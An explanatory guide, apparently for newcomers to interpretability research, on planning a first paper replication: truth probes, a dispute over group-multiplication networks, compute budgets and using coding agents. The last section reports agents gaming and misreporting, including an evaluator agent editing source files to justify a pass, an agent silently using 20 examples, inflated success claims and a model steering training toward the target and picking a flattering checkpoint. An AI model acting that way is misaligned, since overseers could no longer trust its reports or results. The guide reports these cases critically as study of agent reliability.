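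In a much smaller trial, the students could barely program. *Reproducibility efforts as a teaching tool* (Karathanasis, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes a replication project added to an introductory programming course for biologists at Thomas Jefferson University. Seven participants, in four teams, tried to redraw at least five panels each from the figures of a published paper, using the paper's data. They matched 11 of the 28 panels they attempted (39%), where a match meant the same labels and dimensions and similar colours. Karathanasis and colleagues did not ask whether the papers' conclusions were true.

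The instructors considered earlier programming experience the most important factor. The two teams with such experience matched nine of their 15 panels, and the two without it matched two of 13. This is weak evidence, since there were only four teams and each worked on a different paper, but it is what one would expect. The students also struggled because the papers left out the settings used and, in most cases, the code. The instructors concluded that the project would have suited more advanced students better, and that these students could not have managed it without ordinary homework exercises alongside it.

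The trial measured learning only through the teams' own reports. All four teams said the project had improved their programming. One of them had spent an estimated 80 hours and matched none of its seven panels, yet it gave the project the highest possible score for interest and said it now understood the methods better. Students may learn a lot from failed replications, or they may misjudge how much they have learned.

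### What close reproduction can miss

A student who follows a paper exactly will usually run only the tests its authors thought of. A dispute about small networks trained on a mathematical task shows why that can be a problem.

The task uses a group, which in mathematics is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to take two rearrangements, *a* and *b*, and find the single rearrangement, *ab*, that has the same effect as the two combined. They concluded that the networks did this by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can assign each rearrangement a matrix ρ so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

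score(c) = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes *c*, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The right answer gets the highest score because the three matrices then cancel out to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence. The network's outputs followed the formula, and just two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of their variance. The input and output weights looked like tables of the matrices. The neurons in the middle appeared to hold the product. Finally, the network stopped working when the researchers removed the parts their account relied on, while removing the rest did no harm.

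Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that the numbers going into each neuron took only a few distinct values, depending on which coset the rearrangement belonged to. A coset is a block of related rearrangements, such as all those that put object 1 in position 5. A typical neuron receives one number for *a* and one for *b*, and the two cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement puts a particular object in a particular position. Checking all 25 pairs of object and position identifies the answer without multiplying any matrices.

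Two of the original four kinds of evidence fit this account equally well. Stander and colleagues also found that removing the parts they considered unimportant did little harm, and they proved that a network that counts shared cosets produces outputs that correlate with the matrix formula. They found the other two kinds, the tables of matrices and the products, only in a simple case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1.

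They then tested a change that the matrix account gave no reason to expect would help. If a neuron signals whether two numbers cancel, the network's ReLU discards useful information whenever their sum is negative, so replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help. With this change, the network's average error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

A student who reproduced only the first paper's most quotable number would have got something close to 84.8% and concluded, reasonably but wrongly, that she had confirmed the matrix account. If she had tried to reproduce all four kinds of evidence, she might have noticed that two were missing, which is a reason to reproduce closely. But she would probably have blamed her own code. Stander and colleagues could offer another explanation because they had also looked at something the first paper did not emphasise.

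Their explanation was incomplete too. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained precisely how the neurons work together. In the new account, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors the network has learned, and a neuron built from those vectors fits both earlier descriptions. To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program based on cosets gave no guarantee for any of the 100 networks tested. The program based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks.

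Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier team's interventions on a network that could not have used the coset method, and got results in the same direction. Those interventions are therefore weaker evidence than they first seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the coset paper as refuting the claim that networks use the matrix method for every group. This oversimplifies a dispute in which both sides were partly right.

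Later theory has not settled the dispute. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a similar network, with squaring in place of ReLU, each neuron ends up using a single irreducible representation, the simplest kind of matrix assignment. Both original teams had already seen neurons concentrate this way but disagreed about why. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) cites the dispute as a reminder that even experts disagree about what a model has learned.

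Nanda, who recommends replicating one key result, was an author of the first paper. Stander and colleagues thank him for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". A beginner should not try to resolve a dispute like this one, which took specialists years and a lot of algebra, but she can set aside an hour for a measurement missing from the paper. A histogram of the raw activations often works well.

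### What early extension can miss

Now suppose the student skips the replication. She takes the formality script, changes the prompts to build a vector for sarcasm, and finds 17 sarcastic replies with the vector and 15 without it. There may be no single direction for sarcasm, or her setup may be faulty (for instance, the judge can't recognise sarcasm).

She has learned little, as an example with invented but plausible numbers illustrates. Imagine 100 students in her position. Half of them have a correct idea, and 60% have a working setup, whether or not their idea is correct. A student with both sees the effect nine times out of ten. Of the 50 students with correct ideas, 30 have working setups, and 27 of those see the effect. The other 23 get a null result, as do all 50 students with wrong ideas. So nearly a third of the 73 students with null results had a correct idea.

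If they all reproduce the original 80 first, and fix whatever prevents it, perhaps 95% will have working setups. About 57 students then get a null result, and only about seven of them had a correct idea. The original experiment is a positive control, a test with a known answer that shows whether a setup can detect an effect. It would not show whether the judge recognises sarcasm, so she should also test the judge on some replies she has already labelled.

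One successful run may not be enough if the project involves training a network. Late in his project, Rahtz was struggling to train an agent on his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square. He went back to a run that had worked and repeated it three times with the same settings, and it succeeded once. If he had been testing a new idea, he could easily have blamed it for what was only bad luck. Steering a model that is already trained avoids this problem, though the student should still fix the random seed if the model chooses its words at random.

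Readers of her report will have the same difficulty. One of the Amsterdam reports failed to reproduce its paper's results, and a reviewer complained that it was unclear whether the cause was a different experimental setup or a mistake in the code. If she extends a paper without replicating it first, reviewers could make the same complaint about every negative result.

### Choosing between them

In interpretability, the student should nearly always see the original effect before she extends it. How she does this and how long she spends on it depend on the code, the claim and her own skills.

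She should look at the code first, because it limits her other choices. If it runs and she can follow it, rerunning the main result may take only an hour, and she can then follow Rahtz's advice with almost no loss of certainty. If the code is missing, or so tangled that she can't find the line that adds the vector, she should write her own version of one result.

Next she should ask how doubtful the claim is. If other researchers dispute it, or she can think of a simple rival explanation, her extension should keep the original model and data and run an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. For the formality vector, this means comparing replies of equal length. Moving to a new model would add a second source of doubt before she had dealt with the first. If the claim seems secure, a new model or concept is a good choice. Reproducing a whole paper makes sense when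 other people will depend on a doubtful claim, but it is rarely a job for a beginner.

She should divide the remaining time according to her weakest skill. If that is programming, she should write the replication herself, even when good code exists, and keep the extension small. If she is a good engineer, as many people entering the field are, she should reproduce the result with existing code in a morning and spend the rest of the week on the extension, which is also more likely to teach a mentor something new. Someone who has hardly programmed before should do tutorials first.

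For a student who has finished the basics but never trained a probe, the rule gives a clear plan for *The Geometry of Truth*. She writes the probe herself, even though the code has been released, and reproduces one of the paper's cross-topic accuracy figures, which should take a day or two. Next, on the same model, she tests whether the probe is only detecting how well known a city is. If the probe passes that test, she can try it on a newer model.

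## Setting the claim, the hours and the compute before starting

The student has chosen *The Geometry of Truth* and has a rough plan to write a truth probe, reproduce one accuracy figure, and then extend it. She has not decided which figure to reproduce, on which layer of which model, or how closely she has to match it. If she waits until she has results to decide, she will have too many to choose from. The paper has 11 sets of true and false statements. She could train on any set, test on any set, and use any of the 32 layers in a typical small model, which makes 3,872 accuracies, and some of these would look like successes even if the paper's claim were false.

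Writing a one-page plan first prevents this. It takes an hour or two, and she can also use the plan to work out how much memory to rent and how many days to set aside.

### From the paper to one number

She begins by listing the paper's claims. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) makes four. True and false statements form separate clusters in a plot of the model's activations along the two directions in which the activations vary most. A linear probe trained on one topic also works on others. Adding the probe's direction to the activations makes the model treat false statements as true. The mass-mean probe, which is very simple, finds a direction that influences the model more than the one found by the usual method.

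The claim about other topics is the best target. The clusters are pictures, so there is no number to match. The two claims about influence require her to find the right place to intervene, write prompts and measure the effect, and she could make a mistake at each step. But if she leaves them out, she can conclude little about whether the model uses the direction her probe finds, even if the probe is highly accurate. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, the direction from logistic regression, the usual method, moved Llama-2-13B's judgement of false statements only 13% of the way towards its judgement of true ones. The mass-mean direction moved it 77% of the way, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well.

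Next she needs one accuracy figure. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) lists four of the published mass-mean results next to a wording-only baseline, a classifier that uses only the letters and words of each statement, without a language model.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | Wording only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, "larger" and "smaller" | Spanish–English translations | 97% | 97% | 49% |
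| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 96% | 99% | 50% |
| Cities, plain only | Negated cities | 75% | 37% | 35% |
| Number comparisons, "larger" only | Number comparisons, "smaller" | 7% | 55% | 0% |

The bottom two rows show how a truth probe can fail. A probe trained only on sentences like "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" gets 93% of the "smaller" sentences wrong on the 13-billion-parameter model, presumably because it has learned to check whether the bigger number comes first. A student who trained and tested only on "larger" sentences would get an excellent score and never notice the problem. Garg's wording-only classifier also scores 99% on that test.

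The second row suits her best. Any truth probe may really be detecting likely text, since true sentences tend to be more common than false ones. On the plain translations, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.95 between a statement's probability and its truth, so a detector of likely text would do well there. On the negated translations the correlation is negative. For example, "The Spanish word 'gato' does not mean 'cat'" is false, even though it pairs a word with its correct translation. A probe that only recognised likely text would score below 50% on this test, so 96% is hard to explain that way.

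### The data and the direction

The training data is two files of 1,496 statements each. The first has statements like "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", and the second adds "not" to each one. Marks and Tegmark took cities with more than 500,000 people and wrote one true and one false statement about each. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China", for example, would not be mostly true. The test file has 354 negated translations. A Spanish-speaking author removed ambiguous words by hand.

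The student had planned, as an extension, to test whether the probe only detects how well known a city is. Reading this description saves her a day's work, because it shows that every city appears once in a true statement and once in a false one. A probe that detected only how well known a city is would score 50%, so she needs a different extension.

To find the direction, she runs each statement through the model and saves the activation *x* at the final full stop, where the model has read the whole sentence. She averages the activations of the true training statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

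θ = μ(true) − μ(false).

She then scores a new statement by

score(x) = θ · (x − m),

where *m* is the average activation of the file that the statement comes from, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A positive score counts as "true".

Suppose the activations have two dimensions, and the true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1). Then θ is (2, 0) and, with equal numbers of each, *m* is (2, 1). Subtracting *m* from a new activation from the same file, (2.8, 0.4), gives (0.8, −0.6). The activation's score is 2 × 0.8 + 0 × (−0.6) = 1.6, so the probe classifies it as true.

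It is easy to forget to subtract *m*. Activations from different files can lie in quite different regions of activation space, and without the subtraction the probe may call every test statement true and score exactly 50%. It is also easy to read the activation at the wrong position. If she processes several statements at once, the software pads the shorter ones, and the last position may no longer be the full stop. *ARENA chapter 1.3.1 · Linear Probes*, an unofficial companion to a widely used course, lists this among the things to check in a truth-probe notebook.

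Marks and Tegmark also give a version of the formula that corrects for the spread of the activations. They use it only when testing on the same kind of statement as in training, so she can leave it out.

### What later studies change

The student will use two models, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama-2-13B is one of the models used in the paper, so it can serve as a positive control. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dates from 2024, but researchers still use it. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes on all 32 of its layers with an adapted version of the same city data, so she can compare her results with theirs.

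Their study shows why she should not simply copy the layer. The first version of Marks and Tegmark's paper used layer 13 of a 40-layer model, and the same relative depth in Llama-3.1-8B is about layer 10. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain city statements classified those statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but got negated statements almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10. One direction worked for both only in the middle layers. A student who copied the relative depth would therefore choose a layer near the end of the range where the probe fails on negated statements.

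She needs to choose the layer without using the test file. She can hold back a fifth of the cities and use the layer with the highest accuracy on their plain and negated statements combined. In the early layers, plain and negated statements need opposite directions, which should largely cancel when she averages over both, so she should be less likely to pick an early layer. She should keep all the statements about a city on the same side of the split, so that the held-out accuracy comes only from cities the probe was not trained on.

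The prompt's wording also affects the result. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those they had found without the question. The plan should therefore specify that both models receive only the statement, with no question or conversation markers.

Other studies show that she should phrase the claim narrowly, since success on city and translation statements would not give her a general lie detector. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts did much worse on statements that require counting through a list of cities. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among five types of truth. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, which a model tells to please the user, did not transfer to those types, though a probe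 trained on everything together did well on all of them.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) conflicts with her claim less than its title suggests. As Poulis and colleagues point out, it belongs to a line of work on whether a model's own answers are correct, rather than whether a statement it reads is true. It also calls directions nearly orthogonal when their cosine is below 0.5. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a pair at 0.4 would still be much more closely aligned than chance. The poor transfer the paper reports between tasks is a better reason for caution than the angles.

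### The pass mark and the controls

An accuracy measured on a limited number of statements has a margin of error. For an accuracy *p* on *n* statements, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 90% accuracy on 200 statements, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.042, or about 4 points. The probe's accuracy on statements of this kind could plausibly be from 86% to 94%. With all 354 test statements, the margin falls to about 3 points, so she has no reason to use fewer.

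On Llama-2-13B, she has Marks and Tegmark's model, data and method, and should get close to their 96%. Three points either side is a fair allowance for small differences in the training split. On the newer model, she could reasonably set the pass mark at 90%, which is still far above guessing. The mark is lower than the published figure because the model is smaller, and Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean probes did worse than other methods on their 7-billion-parameter model. She should also decide in advance how to describe results below 90%, perhaps calling anything from 60% up to the pass mark partial transfer and anything below 60% a failure. If she gets 89%, she should report that she missed the mark by one point and not treat the difference as important.

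Published pass marks can be much lower. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests whether probes trained on plain statements carry over to negated ones, and counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a probe with 0.51 would pass. AUROC also doesn't depend on the cutoff the probe uses to separate true from false, so a probe that calls every statement true can have a perfect AUROC and an accuracy of 50%. Since the student is trying to match an accuracy figure, she should set her pass mark in accuracy.

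For the shuffled-label baseline, she randomly labels the training statements "true" or "false", calculates a new θ, and tests it against the test file's real labels. She repeats this about 1,000 times, which takes a laptop a few minutes at most. The scores should average about 50%. If the average is much higher, information about the test labels is leaking into her calculation.

But individual shuffles may score well above or below 50%. This is because the difference between two random groups tends to point along the directions in which activations vary most, and Marks and Tegmark found that truth is among those directions on these datasets. She should therefore run many shuffles and check that her real score beats at least 99% of them.

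The random-direction baseline replaces θ with 4,096 random numbers, again about 1,000 times, to show how well an arbitrary direction does. The same check overturned the first explanation of RMU. In both baselines she must keep each direction's original sign. If she reverses every direction that scores below 50%, a score of 30% becomes 70% and the average rises above 50%. An earlier replication and extension, *how well do truth probes generalise*, says in a footnote that it used the labels to choose the sign of its unsupervised probes. That is fair for a method that cannot distinguish true from false by itself, but the signs in the baselines must then be chosen the same way.

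Neither baseline would show whether the wording alone predicts the answer. Garg's wording-only result of 50% does, and it applies to her test because it depends only on the data.

Seeds matter less here than in projects that train a network, because the difference of means has no random starting point. The seed affects only which cities she holds back. Five seeds are enough, and each run takes seconds. Averaging the results does not reduce the 3-point margin, since all five runs use the same 354 test statements.

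### The finished page

| Entry | Decision |
|---|---|
| Claim | A direction learned from plain and negated statements about cities also separates true from false negated translations |
| Published result | 96% on Llama-2-13B |
| Models | Llama-2-13B as a positive control, then Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Data | The authors' three files: 2,992 statements for training and choosing the layer, 354 for testing |
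| Method | Difference of means at the final full stop, bare statements, each file centred on its own average |
| Layer | The authors' choice on Llama-2-13B; on the newer model, the best layer for held-back cities |
| Metric | Accuracy on the test file, averaged over five seeds |
| Baselines | 1,000 shuffles, 1,000 random directions, Garg's wording-only 50% |
| Pass mark | 93% to 99% on Llama-2-13B; at least 90% on the newer model, and better than 99% of the shuffles and random directions |
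| Permitted deviations | The newer model, the rule for its layer, splitting by city |
| Left out | Cluster plots, interventions, logistic regression, Llama-2-70B, the other eight datasets |
| Extension | Train on plain cities only, test on negated ones, layer by layer, on a model that Poulis and colleagues did not use |
| Limits | 30 hours of work, 10 hours of GPU time |

The "left out" row is the hardest to stick to because each item would take only another hour or two. If she thinks of a reason to add one, she can write it down for the extension.

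She should also note which versions of the paper and the data she used. The first version of the paper studied an older model, LLaMA-13B, and reported at least 92% for the transfer from number comparisons to translations. The revised version reports more than 95% on Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. The data may have changed too, since Marks and Tegmark list 1,496 city statements and Poulis and colleagues list 1,594. Writing down the number of rows and the download date takes a minute and may later explain a difference between her result and the published one.

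If she has to make a change, she should write it on the page with the date and the reason, ideally before looking at the test accuracy again. A mentor can then see which decisions she made in advance.

### Memory, storage and cost

A model needs memory roughly equal to its number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. The usual format uses 2 bytes, so a model with eight billion parameters needs 16 GB. Running it takes a little more memory, and a 24 GB GPU is enough. Llama-2-13B needs 26 GB, so she would have to use a bigger GPU, which she can rent for an hour or two. Llama-2-70B would need 140 GB, usually spread over several GPUs, so the plan leaves it out.

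The saved activations are tiny by comparison. Each one is a list of 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each, so 1,500 statements take about 12 MB per layer. All three files at all 32 layers come to less than 1 GB. Saving every word's activation instead of only the last word's would take something like 10 GB, most of which she wouldn't use.

Running the model takes very little compute. The three files contain perhaps 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the total is about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. A modern GPU can do that in well under a minute, which is less time than it takes to download the model.

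She should therefore save the activations once, copy them to her own computer and switch the GPU off. She can run the probe with each seed, and both baselines, on a laptop. She should convert the activations to 32-bit before averaging them, because adding thousands of values in a 16-bit format can introduce rounding errors.

The 10 GPU hours in the plan are mostly for mistakes, such as leaving the machine on while she fixes a library. Rental prices vary between providers and change often, so she should budget in hours and look up the price on the day. The project would cost $20 at an assumed $2 an hour, and only $100 even at $10 an hour.

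These estimates hold only because she isn't training a network. Standard training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: four for its value, four for its gradient, and eight for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. Fully retraining the eight-billion-parameter model would take about 128 GB for these alone.

Cross-layer transcoders are a more extreme case. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes training one for GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million parameters and 12 layers. The transcoder has 49,152 features in each layer. Each feature reads from its own layer and writes to that layer and all later ones, which requires 12 reading matrices and 78 writing matrices. Each matrix has 768 × 49,152 entries, so the transcoder has about 3.4 billion parameters, 27 times as many as GPT-2 Small. Training it in the standard way takes about 54 GB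 of memory.

A single training run would cost about $12. Goodfire trained on 100 million tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, that is 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly six hours on a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour. But a beginner would probably need several attempts. She also couldn't save the activations and work on a laptop, because the inputs and outputs for 100 million tokens would fill about 3.7 terabytes.

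She could not do the project on a larger model. With the same ratio of features to width, a transcoder for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 would have about 600 billion parameters. Training it would take nearly 10 terabytes of GPU memory, or about 120 cards with 80 GB each. Even with an eighth as many features, it would have 75 billion parameters.

Goodfire sensibly tested its transcoder on a task that other researchers had already explained, in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Those researchers had found neurons that favour years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire found transcoder features that promote large numbers, but one of the most influential promoted much the same years whatever the starting year was, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Goodfire says the transcoder found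 relevant features and also points out such differences. Without a pass mark, it's hard to say whether this counts as recovering the known mechanism. Goodfire could have required, for instance, that a minimum share of the top features respond to the starting year in the right direction.

### Where to get the compute

A free notebook service, such as Google Colab, is the easiest place to start. It provides a GPU through the browser, but sessions have a time limit and may stop when the student closes the window. If the GPU has 16 GB of memory, the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model will fill it. She could compress the model to 1 byte per parameter, but this alters the activations slightly and belongs among the permitted deviations. Using a smaller model avoids compression. Poulis and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which needs about 6.4 GB, and Gemma-2-2b-it, which needs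 about 4.2 GB. With either model, she would lose the positive control on Llama-2-13B, so a low score would be harder to interpret.

A rented GPU removes these limits for the price of a few meals. But she pays until she switches it off, and leaving it on over a weekend costs more than the whole project. She should set a spending limit and copy her files off the machine every day.

A funded fellowship can provide a much larger compute budget. MATS, a ten-week research programme in AI safety, gave each fellow in its autumn 2026 cohort $8,000 a month for compute, on top of a $5,000 monthly stipend. At $2 an hour, that pays for 4,000 GPU hours a month, enough to run five cards continuously. A fellow could afford to train transcoders for small models, repeat the runs with several seeds, and study models of 70 billion parameters. The extra money would make little difference to a first replication,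 because the truth-probe project would use 0.25% of a month's compute budget and the fellow would still have only ten weeks.

### Dividing the hours

The student's own time is much harder to predict than compute, which can be estimated with a few multiplications. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz says his project took eight months, although he had expected three and thought that was pessimistic. He had underestimated some stages, but a large part of the delay came from other things in his life. For side projects, he suggests doubling an already pessimistic estimate, which in his case would still have been two months short.

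He also recorded his hours. The first version of the code did not take especially long to write, but getting it to work, even in an environment he considered simple, took four times as long. He spent about $850 on compute, for 442 hours of GPU time and thousands of hours on ordinary processors. The total shocked him; it was partly due to repeating runs with different seeds. A single run cost about $5, so testing an idea with three seeds cost about $15.

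The student can use his ratio to divide up a five-day project at six hours a day.

| Stage | Hours | What she should have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 4 | Both models downloaded, and activations saved for ten statements |
| First result | 3 | An accuracy on the test file, even if it is wrong |
| Debugging | 12 | A score on Llama-2-13B within the pass mark |
| Controls and seeds | 4 | Both baselines, five seeds, and the result on the newer model |
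| Write-up | 4 | Two pages with one table and one plot |
| Unassigned | 3 | Nothing planned |

The plan allows twelve hours for debugging, four times the three hours for coding. That is probably too much, because the student is subtracting two averages, while Rahtz was combining several networks with training runs of up to ten hours. If she needs only two hours for debugging, she can spend the other ten on the extension. If she had planned for two and something had gone wrong, she would have had no time for the controls, which students tend to drop first when they run late. An application task of 12 to 20 hours would leave no room for the extension or the spare hours.

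Setup is worth the four hours set aside for it. To download Llama models, she has to accept a licence and sometimes wait for approval, so she should apply before the project starts. Marks and Tegmark's code repository, *geometry of truth*, includes a command that saves the activations for a chosen model, set of layers and set of files. The command also accepts models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights. If she writes her own script, she can run both on the same ten statements and compare the activations before building on them.

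If she works in the evenings, 30 hours may take a month. She should plan the work in weeks and expect to lose some of them to interruptions, which caused much of Rahtz's delay.

The length of each run should determine how much a researcher thinks beforehand. Suppose her accuracy figure is wrong and she can think of ten equally likely causes. Testing them one at a time takes 5.5 runs on average. If an hour of thought would rule out seven of them, she would need only two runs on average. That hour would save 35 hours of running time if each run takes ten hours, but only about 17 minutes if each takes five minutes, in which case she should start testing at once.

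Before starting a long run, Rahtz asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he imagined it had already failed, asked what had probably gone wrong, fixed that, and asked again. He also recorded as many measurements as he could from each run. He had once overlooked a bug for several months because he ignored a small, unexplained slowdown in his program. His log had separate sections for the output he was working on, his current thoughts, the runs in progress with the question each was meant to answer, and the results.

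Each run of the truth probe takes seconds, so a few lines in a notebook after each change are enough, as long as they include the layer, seed, number of statements and accuracy.

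## How much of the work to give to a coding agent

The plan for the truth probe sets aside three hours to write the code and twelve to debug it. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes files, runs them, reads the errors and tries again, could probably do most of that work in an hour. The student would then have a notebook showing a probe accuracy near 96%, but she might not know why the code subtracts each file's average activation before scoring.

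A working notebook used to be fair evidence that its owner understood the paper, because it was hard to write one without that understanding. An experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) shows how agents weaken that evidence. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Among students who had to write the code themselves, those who scored higher on a web programming quiz built more accurate games, but among students with an agent, quiz scores made no detectable difference to accuracy.

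For each piece of work, the student needs to know whether an agent will get it right and whether she would learn something by doing it herself. An agent will almost certainly subtract two averages correctly, but she started the project to learn how to write those few lines of code.

### Nanda's advice

In September 2025 Nanda advised newcomers to write the code in tutorials themselves, using a language model in the browser only as a tutor and never pasting its code. For research, though, he thinks anyone who doesn't make language models a core part of their coding is making a mistake. He had noticed that one group of his MATS fellows was much stronger than the group six months before it, and he attributed a good part of the difference to better models.

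He preferred Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, to the agent Claude Code, because Cursor makes it easier to read what the model has written. He would use Claude Code for throwaway work and first drafts. If a model has written most of a key experiment, he recommends re-implementing the experiment by hand before writing it up, in case the model left a silly bug.

A first replication falls between Nanda's two cases, because it is research that a newcomer does mainly to learn. He also expected his advice on learning with language models to go out of date fast, and agents have improved a lot since. Silly bugs are now less of a worry, but the loss of learning is still a concern, since a student has even less reason to read code that works the first time. Some newcomers plan to delegate much more than he suggested. *On Learning Mechanistic Interpretability*, a personal post, describes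 a plan to let tools write the vast majority of the code for a project on circuits and still feel the same ownership as if the student had written every line. Since this is only a plan, the post can't show whether it works.

### Ten interpretability replications by an agent

The closest evidence comes from *The Story is Not the Science*, published in February 2026. The researchers gave an agent ten known results to replicate, each with a documented mechanism. The three familiar ones concerned indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, the years in sentences about wars, and modular addition. The others concerned acronyms, gendered pronouns, argument names in Python documentation, balanced brackets, the largest number in a list, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, and heads that suppress repetition. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent which hypothesis to test and suggested some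 methods. The agent had to produce a plan, code and a report.

A second agent then checked the work against a yes-or-no checklist. To judge coherence, it checked whether the conclusions matched the recorded results, whether the code followed the plan, and whether the effects were large enough to matter. To judge reproducibility, it ran the code, repeated the experiment in a fresh session without access to the report, and checked whether the figures agreed within 5%. To judge generalizability, it had up to three tries at finding the same mechanism in another model or in new data. It did the whole evaluation three times, and an item passed only if it passed every time. Human experts worked through the same checklist and ran the code. The researchers evaluated ten open-ended agent projects and ten repositories by human researchers the same way.

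The worst failure was in the indirect-object replication. The agent concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, but its circuit slightly preferred the wrong name on average. The agent had measured how much of the model's preference for the right name the circuit preserved. A complete circuit would score about 100%, and this one scored −4.2%. The researchers suspect that the agent was repeating a conclusion from its training data. Students usually replicate well-known papers, so their agents could do the same.

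In the acronym task, the agent scored its circuit at 0.66 on a correlation measure, and the fresh run got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human expert did not notice. In this case the shortcut happened to make the result look worse. Using only 20 examples for the truth probe would increase the margin of error at 90% accuracy from 3 points to 13. All ten replications also failed the item on error bars and significance tests.

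Agents were only slightly sloppier than people by this measure. Their replications passed 75.0% of the items on average, while the human repositories passed 78.9%.

To find out what running the code added, the researchers also tried one evaluator that could read only the final report and another that could read the code but not run it. The full evaluator agreed with the human experts on more than 80% of the items. The two limited versions agreed with the experts on only about 45%, mostly because they failed work that the experts had passed. A student who only reads an agent's report, even with suspicion, may therefore reject good work as well as miss bad work, so she has to run the code.

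A second agent can help her check, but it also makes mistakes. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited source files to justify a pass, against its instructions. The experts found 20 problems that it missed. In one, an agent had reported a neuron's effect of +0.13 as an average over a whole task when it came only from the translation part. The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and only one reviewed each project, so the agreement figures are rough.

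### Agents on other machine-learning papers

An agent can usually rerun a paper's code if the code already works. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have almost solved an older benchmark that tests this. Its own benchmark, from September, is harder. It uses 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with one result and a tolerance set for each, and the agent has to install the software and work out which experiment to run. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights. The best rates were 27% for papers without weights and 15% for papers without code.

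A student can probably expect higher success rates than these. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and many of the papers take far more work to replicate than a truth probe. The types of mistake are more useful than the rates. The most common agent error, in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents mostly used the paper's own script, and when they had to rebuild something, they checked it against a published figure before going on.

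Most of the failed runs stopped early, after using an average of 29% of their computing budget. The agents also misjudged their own success. One claimed 43 reproductions, but the auditor (another language model) confirmed 10. Another claimed 19, but the auditor found 27.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, an hour to recreate a single figure from a paper. One figure was meant to show that skills an agent learns while exploring a game help it with new tasks. Claude skipped the exploration and wrote the skills by hand, so its figure did not test that claim. In another task, GPT-5.5 could not get a network to learn a regular on-off signal, so it steered it towards the answer through the network's starting weights and extra training targets, then picked a checkpoint that looked good. Falck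 and colleagues chose these examples from the tasks where their own agent had the biggest lead, so the examples don't show how often such things happen.

Agents seem to be worse at scientific judgement than at programming. Falck and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which leading agents were good at engineering but struggled with many scientific aspects of replication. *MLReplicate* (2026) reported in May that none of six automated research systems produced papers that human reviewers considered reliably ready to publish. An agent will probably get the student's accuracy figure right, but she has more reason to doubt its account of what the figure shows.

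### What people learn when AI helps with the code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without help. The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the group without it had run into more errors and had to fix them.

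The way people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
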